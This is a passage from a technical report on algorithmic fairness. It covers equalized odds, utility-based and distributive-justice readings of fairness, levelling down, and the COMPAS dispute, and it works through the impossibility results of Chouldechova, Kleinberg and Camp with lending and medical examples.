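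Smola and Smola tested which groups lose performance under exact equalized odds, measuring performance by TPR − FPR. They used a linear program to choose random thresholds for each group on three datasets: incomes of men and women, COMPAS scores of Black and white defendants, and incomes of white and non-white Californians. They split each dataset in ten different ways. In all 30 cases, the harder-to-predict group lost nothing, and the whole loss fell on the other group.

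This is not guaranteed. In the worked case, group B is harder to predict, and its TPR − FPR falls from 50 points to 46.9 because its original point, (10%, 60%), is outside the region that group A can reach.

Smola and Smola also prove a lower bound on the error rate of any decisions that satisfy equalized odds when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so the gap in selection rates is

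selection gap = ∣p_a − p_b∣ × ∣TPR − FPR∣.

A small selection gap therefore means that TPR and FPR are close together, and the decisions do little to distinguish repayers from defaulters. With p now standing for the base rate of all applicants together, the overall error rate is p × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × FPR. This is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, multiplied by 1 − (TPR − FPR). Substituting the selection gap gives

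error rate ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection gap / ∣p_a − p_b∣).

In the worked case, the base rates are 50% and 20%, and 35% of all applicants would repay. After post-processing, the lender approves 39.1% of group A and 25% of group B, a gap of 14.1 points. With that gap, the lower bound on her error rate is 18.6%, and her actual error rate is 23.3%. If she also had to bring the selection rates within 5 points of each other, her error rate would be at least 29.2%, however good her data. With equal selection rates, the minimum would be 35%, which she could achieve by refusing everyone.

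## What the equal-utility reading assumes

In the worked case, post-processing gave both groups the same error rates and lowered total utility in both. Anyone who defends equalized odds as equal benefit has to explain why that result is fairer. They also have to assume that a decision is worth the same to everyone with the same outcome, that equality is the right goal, and that the outcome is fixed and recorded correctly.

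### The same loan can be worth more to one group

A loan may change the life of an applicant whose family has no savings but barely matter to one whose parents would have lent her the money. Baumann and colleagues cite Sen's argument about resources, which concerns differences like this. Hertweck and colleagues, whose paper supplied the lending weights, suggest that members of a marginalized group might benefit more from a loan than people who are better off in many areas of life.

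When a loan was worth 10 to group A's repayers and 20 to group B's, equal utility meant approving group B's repayers at half group A's rate. That odd result depends on ignoring people's starting positions. Suppose we count them, and group B's repayers start 10 units lower. If group A's TPR is 80%, its repayers gain 10 × 0.8 = 8 units on average, so equality requires −10 + 20 × TPR = 8 in group B. Group B's TPR must then be 90%, rather than the 40% required when starting positions are ignored.

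Equal weights are easier to defend as a rule of impartiality than as an estimate of how much each group benefits. A lender who adjusts approval rates to each group's supposed gains has to guess at those gains, and will give two equally creditworthy applicants different chances because of their group. These are good reasons to ignore differences in benefit between groups, but someone who relies on them is defending equal chances and has given up the claim that equal error rates produce equal benefit.

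### Averages hide differences between individuals

Benefits also vary among repayers in the same group. Let a loan add Δ_i to the utility of repayer i. Only approved repayers receive this addition, so the average for group a is

E(U ∣ Y = 1, A = a) = average w01 + TPR_a × (average Δ_i among approved repayers).

Equal TPRs therefore give equal utility only if refusal is equally bad on average in both groups and approved repayers gain equally. It isn't enough that repayers as a whole would gain equally from approval.

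Suppose half of each group's repayers would gain 20 from being approved rather than refused, because no other bank will lend to them, and the other half would gain 2. The average gain is 11, as with the earlier weights, and every refusal is worth −1. The lender approves half the repayers in each group, but in group A these are the people who gain 20 and in group B the people who gain 2. Repayers then average −1 + 0.5 × 20 = 9 in group A and −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 in group B. An auditor using the average gain would have calculated 4.5 for both. A smaller gap could arise if the score tracks savings more closely in one group than in the other, since applicants with savings may need the loan least.

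In Baumann and colleagues' framework, the weights can depend on further attributes, such as socioeconomic status, and in principle every person could have a separate utility function. They concede that such functions are hard to define.

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck and colleagues give a different reply. They use group averages only to check for bias between groups, and add a separate test for inequality between individuals, which could be the variance of utility among equally deserving people. With the lending weights, the standard deviation of repayers' utility is 11 × √(TPR × (1 − TPR)), which is 4.4 for a lender who approves 80% of repayers in both groups and 5.5 for one who tosses a coin. Both lenders can satisfy equalized odds, but the coin toss gives equally deserving people more unequal utility. The two tests can favor different decision rules, and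 Hertweck and colleagues regard how to balance them as a moral question.

### Whether equality is the right goal

Baumann and colleagues use the example of a new cancer drug to illustrate a problem with equality. The drug cures everyone who takes it. Patients with Y = 1 have negligible or no side effects, while patients with Y = 0 need further treatment that significantly lowers their quality of life for the next year. The drug and the further treatment are both expensive, so the hospital gives the drug only to patients with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Because the clinical trials recruited an unrepresentative set of patients, minority patients are much more likely to have side effects, and the hospital therefore gives the drug to a smaller share of them.

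The example measures utility in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is the loss of a year of full health.

| Patient | Weight | Utility over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, no side effects | w11 | 0 |
| Untreated | w01 and w00 | −0.4 |
| Treated, side effects | w10 | −0.8 |

Treatment raises a patient's utility by 0.4 if they avoid side effects and lowers it by 0.4 if they don't. Baumann and colleagues print the gain as a move from −0.4 to −0.8, which must be a slip. For a patient with chance p of avoiding side effects, treatment has an expected utility of −0.8 × (1 − p). This equals −0.4, the utility without treatment, when p is 50%, so the hospital's cutoff happens to be the patients' own break-even point.

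A problem with demographic parity here is that raising the minority's treatment rate means treating patients who can expect to be worse off for it. The criterion may look right because a tendency to have side effects doesn't make anyone less deserving of a life without cancer.

To see the size of the effect, suppose each group has 100 patients. In the minority group, 30 patients have a 70% chance of avoiding side effects and 70 have a 30% chance. In the majority group, 70 have a 70% chance and 30 have a 30% chance.

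| Rule | Minority average | Majority average |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients above 50% | −0.352 | −0.288 |
| Treat half of each group | −0.384 | −0.320 |
| Treat 30% of each group | −0.352 | −0.352 |
| Best rule under equalized odds | −0.381 | −0.317 |

Treating half of each group makes both groups worse off and leaves the gap between them at 0.064. Equalized odds does almost as badly. Under the hospital's rule, the TPR is 50% for the minority and 84% for the majority, and the FPR is 16% for the minority and 50% for the majority. To equalize both rates with the least loss of utility, the hospital would treat about a quarter of the minority patients whose chance is 30% and withhold the drug from about a quarter of the majority patients whose chance is 70%.

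Every patient whose treatment changes under equalized odds can expect to be worse off. Minority patients who would avoid side effects do have a better chance of treatment, 63% instead of 50%, but no patient knows in advance that she is one of them.

Treating 30% of each group makes the averages equal, but it leaves the majority worse off than under the hospital's rule and the minority no better off. This is levelling down, and the levelling-down objection is that a change that harms some people and helps nobody can't make things fairer. Hertweck and colleagues repeat a starker case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and there are only forty units. All ten would die if the medicine were shared equally, but eight could survive if they got five units each.

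Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field levels down by default because it measures fairness only as a gap between groups. They accept that helping a disadvantaged group may reduce accuracy, but they object to making a model perform worse for a better-off group when this does nothing for the worse-off one. In cancer detection, for example, worse performance means missing more people who have cancer. They also think levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people it affects and wastes an opportunity to reduce long-standing inequalities.

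Some egalitarians, including the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, answer that equality is the best account of what justice is, even when it levels down, but that justice has to compete with other values. On this view, treating 30% of each group is fairer in one respect but still a bad policy. This is consistent, but it means that satisfying equalized odds doesn't settle what a hospital or lender should do.

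A more practical answer is to collect better data instead of making anyone's outcomes worse. Baumann and colleagues doubt that this will always be enough, because social inequalities persist even in good data. They also suggest combining equality with a guarantee against levelling down. The hospital would then equalize utility only as far as it can without making any group worse off than with no fairness requirement.

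### What other patterns would require

Three other patterns permit some inequality. Maximin chooses the rule under which the worst-off group does best. Prioritarianism maximizes

k × E(U) of the worse-off group + E(U) of the better-off group, with k > 1,

so gains to the worse-off group count for more. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a threshold t, and permits any inequality above it.

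In the cancer example, the highest average the minority can reach is −0.352. Maximin therefore rules out treating half of each group, but it permits treating 30% of each, because the worst-off group's average is still −0.352. It blocks levelling down only when the worst-off group also loses. Prioritarianism rules out both policies because it always gives the majority's loss some weight. The sufficientarian verdict depends on the threshold, since treating half of each group fails at −0.36 but every rule in the table passes at −0.40.

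These patterns work differently when we apply them within outcome classes. With the lending weights, a loan adds 11 to a repayer's utility, so maximin among repayers pushes both groups' TPRs towards 100%. A loan subtracts 5 from a defaulter's utility, so maximin among defaulters pushes both FPRs towards 0%. Without perfect prediction, the lender can't achieve both. Someone has to weigh a repayer's gain against a defaulter's loss, which exact equalized odds doesn't require. Prioritarianism leads to the same conflict.

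The earlier paper by Hertweck and colleagues avoids this in its lending case study by applying maximin only to men and women who would repay. On German credit data, the bank's most profitable rule left women with lower average utility than men. The rule that did best on maximin approved everyone who would repay, but it lost the bank money, as did most of the efficient compromises between profit and maximin. The gap between men and women also didn't shrink steadily as the worse-off group's utility rose.

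The sufficientarian version is easier to use because it becomes a limit on each rate. With thresholds t1 for repayers and t0 for defaulters, each group must satisfy

TPR ≥ (t1 − w01)/Δ1,

FPR ≤ (t0 − w00)/Δ0,

where the second inequality points that way because Δ0 is negative. If t1 is 6 and t0 is −1, the TPR must be at least 63.6% and the FPR at most 20%. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose limits of this kind under the name "minimum rate constraints", and call the approach levelling up.

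In the audit that found group A at (20%, 80%) and group B at (10%, 60%), group A already meets both limits, so its decisions can stay as they are. To bring group B up to 63.6%, the lender could randomly approve 9.1% of the people the model refused. About 7 more repayers and 65 more defaulters would get loans, lowering group B's total utility by 247, compared with 170 when equalized odds was enforced. Minimum rates therefore spare group A a loss of 853, but whether group B gains depends on how well the lender can find the repayers it has been refusing.

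Applying these patterns to group averages can also mislead. Suppose the threshold is what a person needs to survive. In one group, 95% of people are just above it and 5% are far below, so the average is below the threshold. In another, 95% are just below and 5% are far above, so the average is above the threshold. A rule based on averages would judge that only the second group has enough, although 95% of its members do not. Hertweck and colleagues therefore compare the share of each group that reaches the threshold. For maximin, they suggest comparing the average utility of the worst-off 5% in each group.

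With the lending weights, the sufficientarian test becomes equalized odds if the threshold for having enough lies between the values of refusal and approval for both repayers and defaulters. Someone who believes that justice only requires people to have enough can therefore still use equalized odds to check whether those who fall short are concentrated in one group. The maximin test is less useful here. If the lender approves 80% of repayers in one group and 40% in the other, the worst-off 5% of repayers in both groups have all been refused, at a utility of −1, so the test shows no difference. Requiring equal shares above the threshold also allows levelling down, because the lender could close a gap by lowering the share in every group. Requiring a minimum share in every group avoids that problem but still allows 90% of one group and 100% of another to be above the threshold.

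### When the decision changes the outcome

All of this treats Y as a fixed fact about a person. But a prison sentence can change whether someone reoffends. Blandin and Kash define fairness in a way that allows for this. Let W_m be a person's welfare under decision rule m, and C_m the cost to the decision maker. A good result for the person is welfare of at least τ, and a good result for the decision maker is a cost of at most ρ. A person is qualified, written Γ = 1, if there is an available rule m′ with

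W_m′ ≥ τ and C_m′ ≤ ρ.

Otherwise Γ = 0. Their version of equality of opportunity is

P(W_m ≥ τ ∣ Γ = 1, A = a) = P(W_m ≥ τ ∣ Γ = 1, A = b).

Their version of equalized odds adds the same equation for Γ = 0.

They apply this to a judge who releases (D = 1) or detains (D = 0) inmates, in an example adapted from Imai and Jiang. Y = 1 means the inmate does not reoffend. There are four types of inmate, and each group has 500 people.

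| Type | Reoffends if released | Reoffends if detained | Minority released | Majority released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 30 of 150 | 20 of 100 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 20 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 10 of 90 | 80 of 160 |
| Safe | No | No | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

An auditor who uses observed outcomes counts the inmates who did not reoffend. In each group, these are the 200 safe inmates, the 20 backlash inmates whom the judge released, and the 80 preventable inmates whom the judge detained. The judge released 180 of these 300 (60%) in both groups, so equality of opportunity holds.

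However, the judge's decisions affected who was included in the comparison. Detaining 40 of the 60 minority backlash inmates caused them to reoffend, which removed them from it. This is a self-fulfilling prediction. Blandin and Kash treat release as the good result for the inmate and no reoffending as the good result for the judge, so the qualified inmates are those who would not reoffend if released. These are the safe and backlash types, whatever the judge decides. Of these inmates, the judge released 180 of 260 (69.2%) in the minority group and 180 of 240 (75%) in the majority group, a disparity that the earlier comparison did not show.

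This table violates equalized odds, because the observed FPRs are 20% and 50%. But equalized odds can hold even when qualified inmates in the two groups are released at different rates. Suppose the majority group instead had 170 dangerous inmates, of whom the judge released 30, and 90 preventable inmates, of whom the judge released 10. The observed rates would then be (20%, 60%) in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds, but the release rates for qualified inmates would still be 69.2% and 75%.

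Nobody can observe an inmate's type. A detained backlash inmate who reoffends looks the same in the records as a detained dangerous one, because nobody sees what either would have done if released. Blandin and Kash define the right quantity, but an auditor needs a causal model to estimate it, and mistakes in the model carry over into the fairness measure.

The choice of welfare threshold also matters. Blandin and Kash compared four classifiers on 1,000 German loan records, with men and women as the groups. Two support vector machines were more accurate and scored better on demographic parity and equality of opportunity, but two decision trees led to fewer defaults and scored better on a demographic-parity measure based on welfare. For that measure, they used the lender's costs as the applicants' welfare and set the threshold so that only a default fell below it, which means a bank that refused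 everyone would have scored perfectly.

### Missing and biased outcomes

Defining Y for a refused applicant as whether they would repay if approved is like defining qualified inmates by what they would do if released. Y then doesn't depend on the decision, but records like LendingClub's still don't include those outcomes.

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, give three examples. A hiring model may learn from appraisal scores that reflect managers' biases. Bank clerks may be more lenient about repayment deadlines for men, so women's records contain more late payments. Doctors may have underdiagnosed a disease in some groups, which makes it look rarer in those groups than it is.

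Such errors can make fair decisions look unfair. Suppose a lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, but the records wrongly list 50 of group B's 200 repayers as defaulters. The lender approved 40 of those 50. Group B then has 850 recorded defaulters, of whom the lender approved 200, so its recorded FPR is 23.5%, compared with 20% in group A. To close this gap, the lender would have to refuse more people in group B, even though the original decisions satisfied equalized odds.

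The same errors can make unfair decisions look perfect. A model that predicted the records exactly would have a recorded TPR of 100% and FPR of 0% in both groups, but it would refuse 50 creditworthy people in group B and none in group A. Better prediction is normally the best way to satisfy equalized odds, but here it makes the decisions less fair because the model learns the clerks' bias.

This is a problem for every criterion that uses Y, including predictive parity and overall accuracy. Demographic parity avoids it by ignoring outcomes, with the costs seen in the cancer example. The direct solution is to measure the outcome better, for instance by applying one deadline to everyone. (Even a perfectly recorded Y may be the wrong basis for people's claims, which is a separate moral question.)

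### Whether thinking about utility changes people's judgments

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested part of this approach in a laboratory experiment at the University of Zurich in March 2024. The 109 participants had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and their average age was 23. They judged a fictional American employment agency that used predictions to decide which unemployed people got places in a job coaching program. Y = 1 meant that a person would find a job after coaching, and nobody could find one without it. The agency gave places to 88% of white job seekers and 67% of Black job seekers.

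All participants first rated the fairness of the allocation from 1 to 7 and answered questions about the two kinds of error. The 54 people in the baseline condition then chose one of four fairness criteria from a list. The other 55 reached a criterion by choosing one of three tables showing who benefits from coaching, with each benefit set at 0 or 1, and then deciding whether to compare all job seekers or only those with Y = 1. Finally, all participants calculated the gap between Black and white job seekers under their criterion and rated fairness again.

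In the guided condition, 25 people chose the table in which only those who get coaching and find a job benefit, and 15 chose each of the others. On whose benefit to compare, 31 of the 55 restricted the comparison to people with Y = 1. The results in the paper imply these final choices:

| Criterion | Baseline (54 people) | Guided (55 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | 19 | 6 |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 8 |
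| Equality of opportunity | 17 | 31 |
| Equal share of the whole group who get coaching and find a job | 4 | 10 |

Kandul and colleagues conclude that guidance changed people's preferences, and they emphasize the rise in the last row, which they consider the best match for the scenario. The evidence for that rise is weaker than they report. They give a z-score of 3.28, but comparing 10 of 55 with 4 of 54 gives about 1.7, below the usual cutoff of 1.96.

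The larger shift towards equality of opportunity may come from the experiment's design. Three of the six combinations of table and comparison group led to equality of opportunity, so people choosing at random would have picked it half the time. The guided choices fit random choice well (p = 0.64). The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of thinking about utility from the effect of a set of options that favored one answer.

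Guidance had no detectable effect on how fair participants thought the allocation was. Participants who calculated a larger gap rated the allocation as less fair, and the choice of criterion made no significant difference beyond that.

Equalized odds wasn't among the options, although it would have revealed a gap that equality of opportunity doesn't measure. The published accuracy and selection figures imply TPRs of about 95% for white and 87% for Black job seekers. (The paper gives TPRs of 78% and 69%, which match the positive predictive values.) Among people who would not find a job, the agency gave places to about 70% of white and 45% of Black job seekers. This 25-point gap matters if coaching has value for people who stay unemployed, and 15 of the 55 guided participants chose the table in which it does.

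## Why equalized odds conflicts with calibration

Equalized odds compares people who have the same outcome. A lender might also want approved applicants, or applicants with a given score, to repay at the same rate in every group. When base rates differ, the lender usually can't have both. Smola and Smola trace conflicts of this kind to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. The debate intensified in 2016 with a dispute about American criminal courts.

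### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool developed by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica's news investigation *Machine Bias* accused the tool of bias against Black defendants. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, set out the method and the counts.

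The reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores from Broward County, Florida, which uses them mainly to decide whether to hold defendants before trial. They matched the scores to later criminal records and kept 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. A new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more counted as "higher risk". Their counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
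|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False omission rate | 35.0% | 28.8% |

Here Y = 1 means reoffending and D = 1 means a higher-risk label. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get the label. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to get a low-risk score.

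Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also disputed the charge of bias. ProPublica's own counts partly support Northpointe's reply, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended. The rates match only roughly, however. Among low-risk defendants, the reoffending rate was six percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and ProPublica found higher reoffending among Black defendants in every risk category. These differences are still small compared with the gaps of about 20 points in the error rates.

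Both sides could therefore cite accurate figures from the same data. It remained unclear whether Northpointe could have built a tool that satisfied both.

### The proof from Bayes' rule

The conflict is easiest to see using odds instead of probabilities. If a share p of a group would repay (the group's base rate), the odds of repaying are p/(1 − p). A base rate of 50% gives odds of 1, and 20% gives 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

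Approved repayers make up p × TPR of a group, and approved defaulters make up (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an approved applicant would repay:

odds after approval = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

The same division for refused applicants gives

odds after refusal = p/(1 − p) × (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR).

These equations are Bayes' rule in odds form, and the factor on the right of each is a likelihood ratio. TPR/FPR is the lender's approval rate for repayers divided by its approval rate for defaulters, so it measures how strongly an approval indicates repayment.

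Equalized odds gives both groups the same TPR and the same FPR, and so the same two likelihood ratios, one for each decision. If the groups start with different odds, multiplying both by the same ratio leaves them with different odds, unless the ratio is zero or infinite. For the lender who approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, approval multiplies the odds of repayment by 80/20 = 4, and refusal multiplies them by 20/80 = 1/4.

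| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the decision | 1 | 1/4 |
| Odds after approval | 4 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% |
| Odds after refusal | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| False omission rate | 20% | 5.9% |

Group B's odds are a quarter of group A's at every stage because the groups have different base rates and the decision is equally strong evidence in both.

This gives the lender a reason to look at applicants' group even after her model has approved them. If a default costs her as much as a repaid loan earns, she makes money on group A's approvals and only breaks even on group B's. Kleinberg and colleagues argue more generally that when a score means different things in different groups, its users have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently.

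COMPAS shows the conflict from the other direction, because its unequal error rates brought the predictive values for the two races close together. A higher-risk label multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.61 for Black defendants and by 2.23 for white defendants. The starting odds were 1.06 and 0.65, so the odds after the label were 1.70 and 1.45, which correspond to the positive predictive values of 63% and 59% in the table. If COMPAS had had the error rates of the whole sample for both races, an FPR of 32% and a TPR of 63%, the positive predictive values would have been 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. The gap would have grown from about 4 points to more than 11.

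The formulas also explain the effects of an error in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing mistake had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. If the sample contains too many reoffenders but they are otherwise typical, the mistake should change the predictive values and have little effect on the error rates, as it did, because the odds after a decision depend on the base rate and the TPR and FPR don't. With the overall error rates unchanged, correcting the base rate lowers the overall positive predictive value from 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's main finding, which concerns error rates, less than it affects the predictive values, which are closest to Northpointe's reply.

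### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova states the conflict as an equation that every set of yes-or-no decisions must satisfy. Write PPV for the positive predictive value. Among approved applicants, a share PPV would repay and a share 1 − PPV would default, so the ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers is

(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity:

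FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Chouldechova writes the last factor as 1 − FNR, which is the same thing. We can check it on the lending example:

- Group A: 1 × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.2.
- Group B: 0.25 × (0.5/0.5) × 0.8 = 0.2.

The identity relates the base rate p, PPV, TPR and FPR within each group. If two groups have the same PPV, TPR and nonzero FPR, then p/(1 − p) must also be the same for both, so their base rates are equal. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the same argument, but uses "calibration" for what this report calls predictive parity.

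A lender can also use the identity to work out what predictive parity would require. Suppose she wants group B's approved applicants to repay at the same 80% rate as group A's. If she keeps group B's TPR at 80%, its FPR has to be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. She must then approve 160 of group B's 200 repayers but only 40 of its 800 defaulters, compared with 160 defaulters under equalized odds. If she instead keeps the FPR at group A's 20%, a PPV of 80% would require a TPR of 320%, so she can't reach it even by approving every repayer.

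### Scores and the Kleinberg theorem

Northpointe's reply concerned the scores themselves, which can take many values, so Kleinberg and colleagues study scores between 0 and 1. They require calibration within groups, meaning that in each group a share s of the people with score s have Y = 1. They also require the two balance conditions described earlier, which are equal average scores across groups for people with Y = 1 and for people with Y = 0. Separation implies both balance conditions, so a theorem that rules out equal averages also rules out separation.

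A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. This theorem holds however the score is produced, including when it uses the person's group, involves chance, or comes from a human expert's judgment.

Group B has the same four scores as group A, and each score again equals the share of group B members with that score who would repay.

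| Score | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Group B repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 80 | 56 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 320 | 96 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 580 | 29 |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Yet borrowers who repay have an average score of 0.71 in group A and 0.44 in group B, and those who default have an average score of 0.29 in group A and 0.14 in group B.

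No other calibrated scores could raise group B's averages to group A's. Calibration requires that, among people with the same score, the scores add up to the number who would repay. Group B's scores must therefore add up to 200, its number of repayers. If its 800 defaulters averaged 0.29, as group A's do, their scores alone would add up to 232.

Smola and Smola give a short general proof. Let m1 be the average score of people with Y = 1 and m0 the average score of people with Y = 0. By the balance conditions, these are the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

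p_a = p_a × m1 + (1 − p_a) × m0,

p_b = p_b × m1 + (1 − p_b) × m0.

Subtract the equation for group b from the equation for group a:

p_a − p_b = (p_a − p_b) × (m1 − m0).

If the base rates differ, we can divide by p_a − p_b, which leaves m1 − m0 = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so m1 must be 1 and m0 must be 0. Because m1 and m0 are averages, everyone with Y = 1 must then score 1 and everyone with Y = 0 must score 0, which makes the score a perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the same argument by drawing each group's equation as a line in m0 and m1. Lines for different base rates cross only at m0 = 0 and m1 = 1.

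The proof makes very little use of calibration. All it needs is that each group's average score equals its base rate, which a badly calibrated score can also satisfy. (Weaker assumptions still lead to the same conflict.)

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so calibration in this strict sense doesn't apply to them directly. Smola and Smola extend the result to sufficiency by replacing each score s with f(s), the share of its holders who have Y = 1. Sufficiency makes this share the same in both groups, so the new score is calibrated. If the original score satisfies separation, the new score does too, because it depends only on the original. The proof then shows that f(S) = Y, so no score is held by both repayers and defaulters. This extension requires full separation, because equal averages of S do not guarantee equal averages of f(S).

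### When both can hold

If base rates are equal, the conflict disappears for yes-or-no decisions. The groups then have equal prior odds, and equalized odds gives them equal likelihood ratios, so the odds of the outcome given each decision are also equal, which is sufficiency. For scores, equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions but don't guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues note that giving everyone the common base rate as a score would meet them, though such a score is useless for deciding whom to approve.

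If base rates differ, a decision avoids the conflict only when its likelihood ratio is zero or infinite, because those are the only ratios that give equal results when multiplied by different odds. This assumes that each group contains both repayers and defaulters, since otherwise one of the error rates would be undefined. For approvals, the ratio is zero or infinite when the TPR or the FPR is 0%, and for refusals when either of them is 100%.

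| Decisions under equalized odds | TPR and FPR | What also holds |
|---|---|---|
| No defaulter gets a loan, but some repayers do | FPR 0%, TPR above 0% | Predictive parity, with a PPV of 100% |
| No repayer gets a loan, but some defaulters do | TPR 0%, FPR above 0% | Predictive parity, with a PPV of 0% |
| Every repayer gets a loan, but some defaulters don't | TPR 100%, FPR below 100% | Equal false omission rates of 0% |
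| Every defaulter gets a loan, but some repayers don't | FPR 100%, TPR below 100% | Equal false omission rates of 100% |
| Perfect prediction | TPR 100%, FPR 0% | Sufficiency |
| Perfectly inverted prediction | TPR 0%, FPR 100% | Sufficiency |

Sufficiency requires both equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates, which leaves only the last two rows. Inverted prediction means lending to every defaulter and to no repayer. Sufficiency holds because the decision determines the outcome, but a score of 1 for people who never repay is not calibrated. Swapping the two scores would make the predictions perfect.

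An FPR of 0% is the exception a lender might try for. Suppose she approves 60% of repayers and no defaulters in either group. Every approved applicant repays, so predictive parity holds. The repayment rates among refused applicants still differ, since 200 of the 700 people she refuses in group A would have repaid (28.6%), compared with 80 of 880 in group B (9.1%). To achieve an FPR of 0% while still approving people, she has to identify applicants who are certain to repay. No threshold on the four-score table can do this, because 5% of applicants with the top score would default.

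A lender who refuses everybody has no approved applicants to compare, so predictive parity is vacuous. Her false omission rate for each group equals that group's base rate, so sufficiency fails if the base rates differ.

### One threshold for a calibrated score

The impossibility theorems show that at least one condition fails, but not which error rate will differ or in which direction. *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) determines both for a single threshold applied to everyone, under two assumptions. First, each score corresponds to the same outcome rate in both groups, and this rate rises with the score. Second, the scores have the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that as the score rises, people from the group with more positive outcomes become steadily more common relative to people from the other group.

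The four-score example satisfies both conditions. Group A has 200 applicants with a score of 0.95 and group B has 20, so the ratio of A to B is 10. The ratio falls to 3.75 at 0.70, 0.94 at 0.30 and 0.34 at 0.05.

Camp proves that the group with the higher base rate then has a higher selection rate, FPR and TPR at every threshold except those that approve or refuse everyone. So when base rates differ, equality of opportunity and FPR parity both fail, and assuming either one alone is enough to produce the contradiction.

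| Threshold | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (2%, 38%) | (0.1%, 9.5%) |
| 0.5 | (20%, 80%) | (3.1%, 37.5%) |
| 0.1 | (62%, 98%) | (31.1%, 85.5%) |

Even predictive parity can fail for a calibrated score. At a threshold of 0.5, 80% of group A's approved applicants would repay, compared with 75% of group B's, because 40% of group A's approved applicants have the top score and only 20% of group B's do. Calibration applies to each score separately, while predictive parity averages over everyone above the threshold. This gap is consistent with Camp's theorem, under which the group with the higher base rate has a PPV at least as high as the other group's.

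The theorem also sets a minimum size for the disparity. If group a has the higher base rate, at least one of these must hold:

FNR_b/FNR_a ≥ p_a/p_b,

FPR_a/FPR_b ≥ (1 − p_b)/(1 − p_a).

In the example, at a threshold of 0.5, the false negative rates are 62.5% and 20%. Their ratio is 3.1, compared with a bound of 2.5. The ratio of the false positive rates is 6.4, compared with a bound of 1.6.

Camp finds that COMPAS roughly satisfies the assumptions and exceeds both bounds at ProPublica's cutoff. On ProPublica's counts, the ratio of false negative rates is 1.7, above the bound of 1.3, and the ratio of false positive rates is 1.9, above the bound of 1.25. A large part of the disparity ProPublica reported would therefore appear in any approximately calibrated score with similar distributions and one cutoff. The theorem does not show that the distributions are free of bias, or that the arrests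 behind them measure crime equally well in both groups.

How often the assumptions hold is an empirical question. Camp cites Gaebler and Goel, who found the monotone likelihood ratio property in models of reoffending, loan repayment, police searches and law school admissions. An auditor can check for this property using a model's scores, without knowing anyone's true risk.

The theorem doesn't apply if the lender sets a different threshold for each group. She could raise group B's TPR to 80% by also approving about 89% of its applicants who score 0.30, while refusing everyone in group A with that score. Applicants with the same chance of repaying would then be treated differently. Group B's FPR would rise to 28%, above group A's 20%, so equalized odds would still fail.

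### Demographic parity

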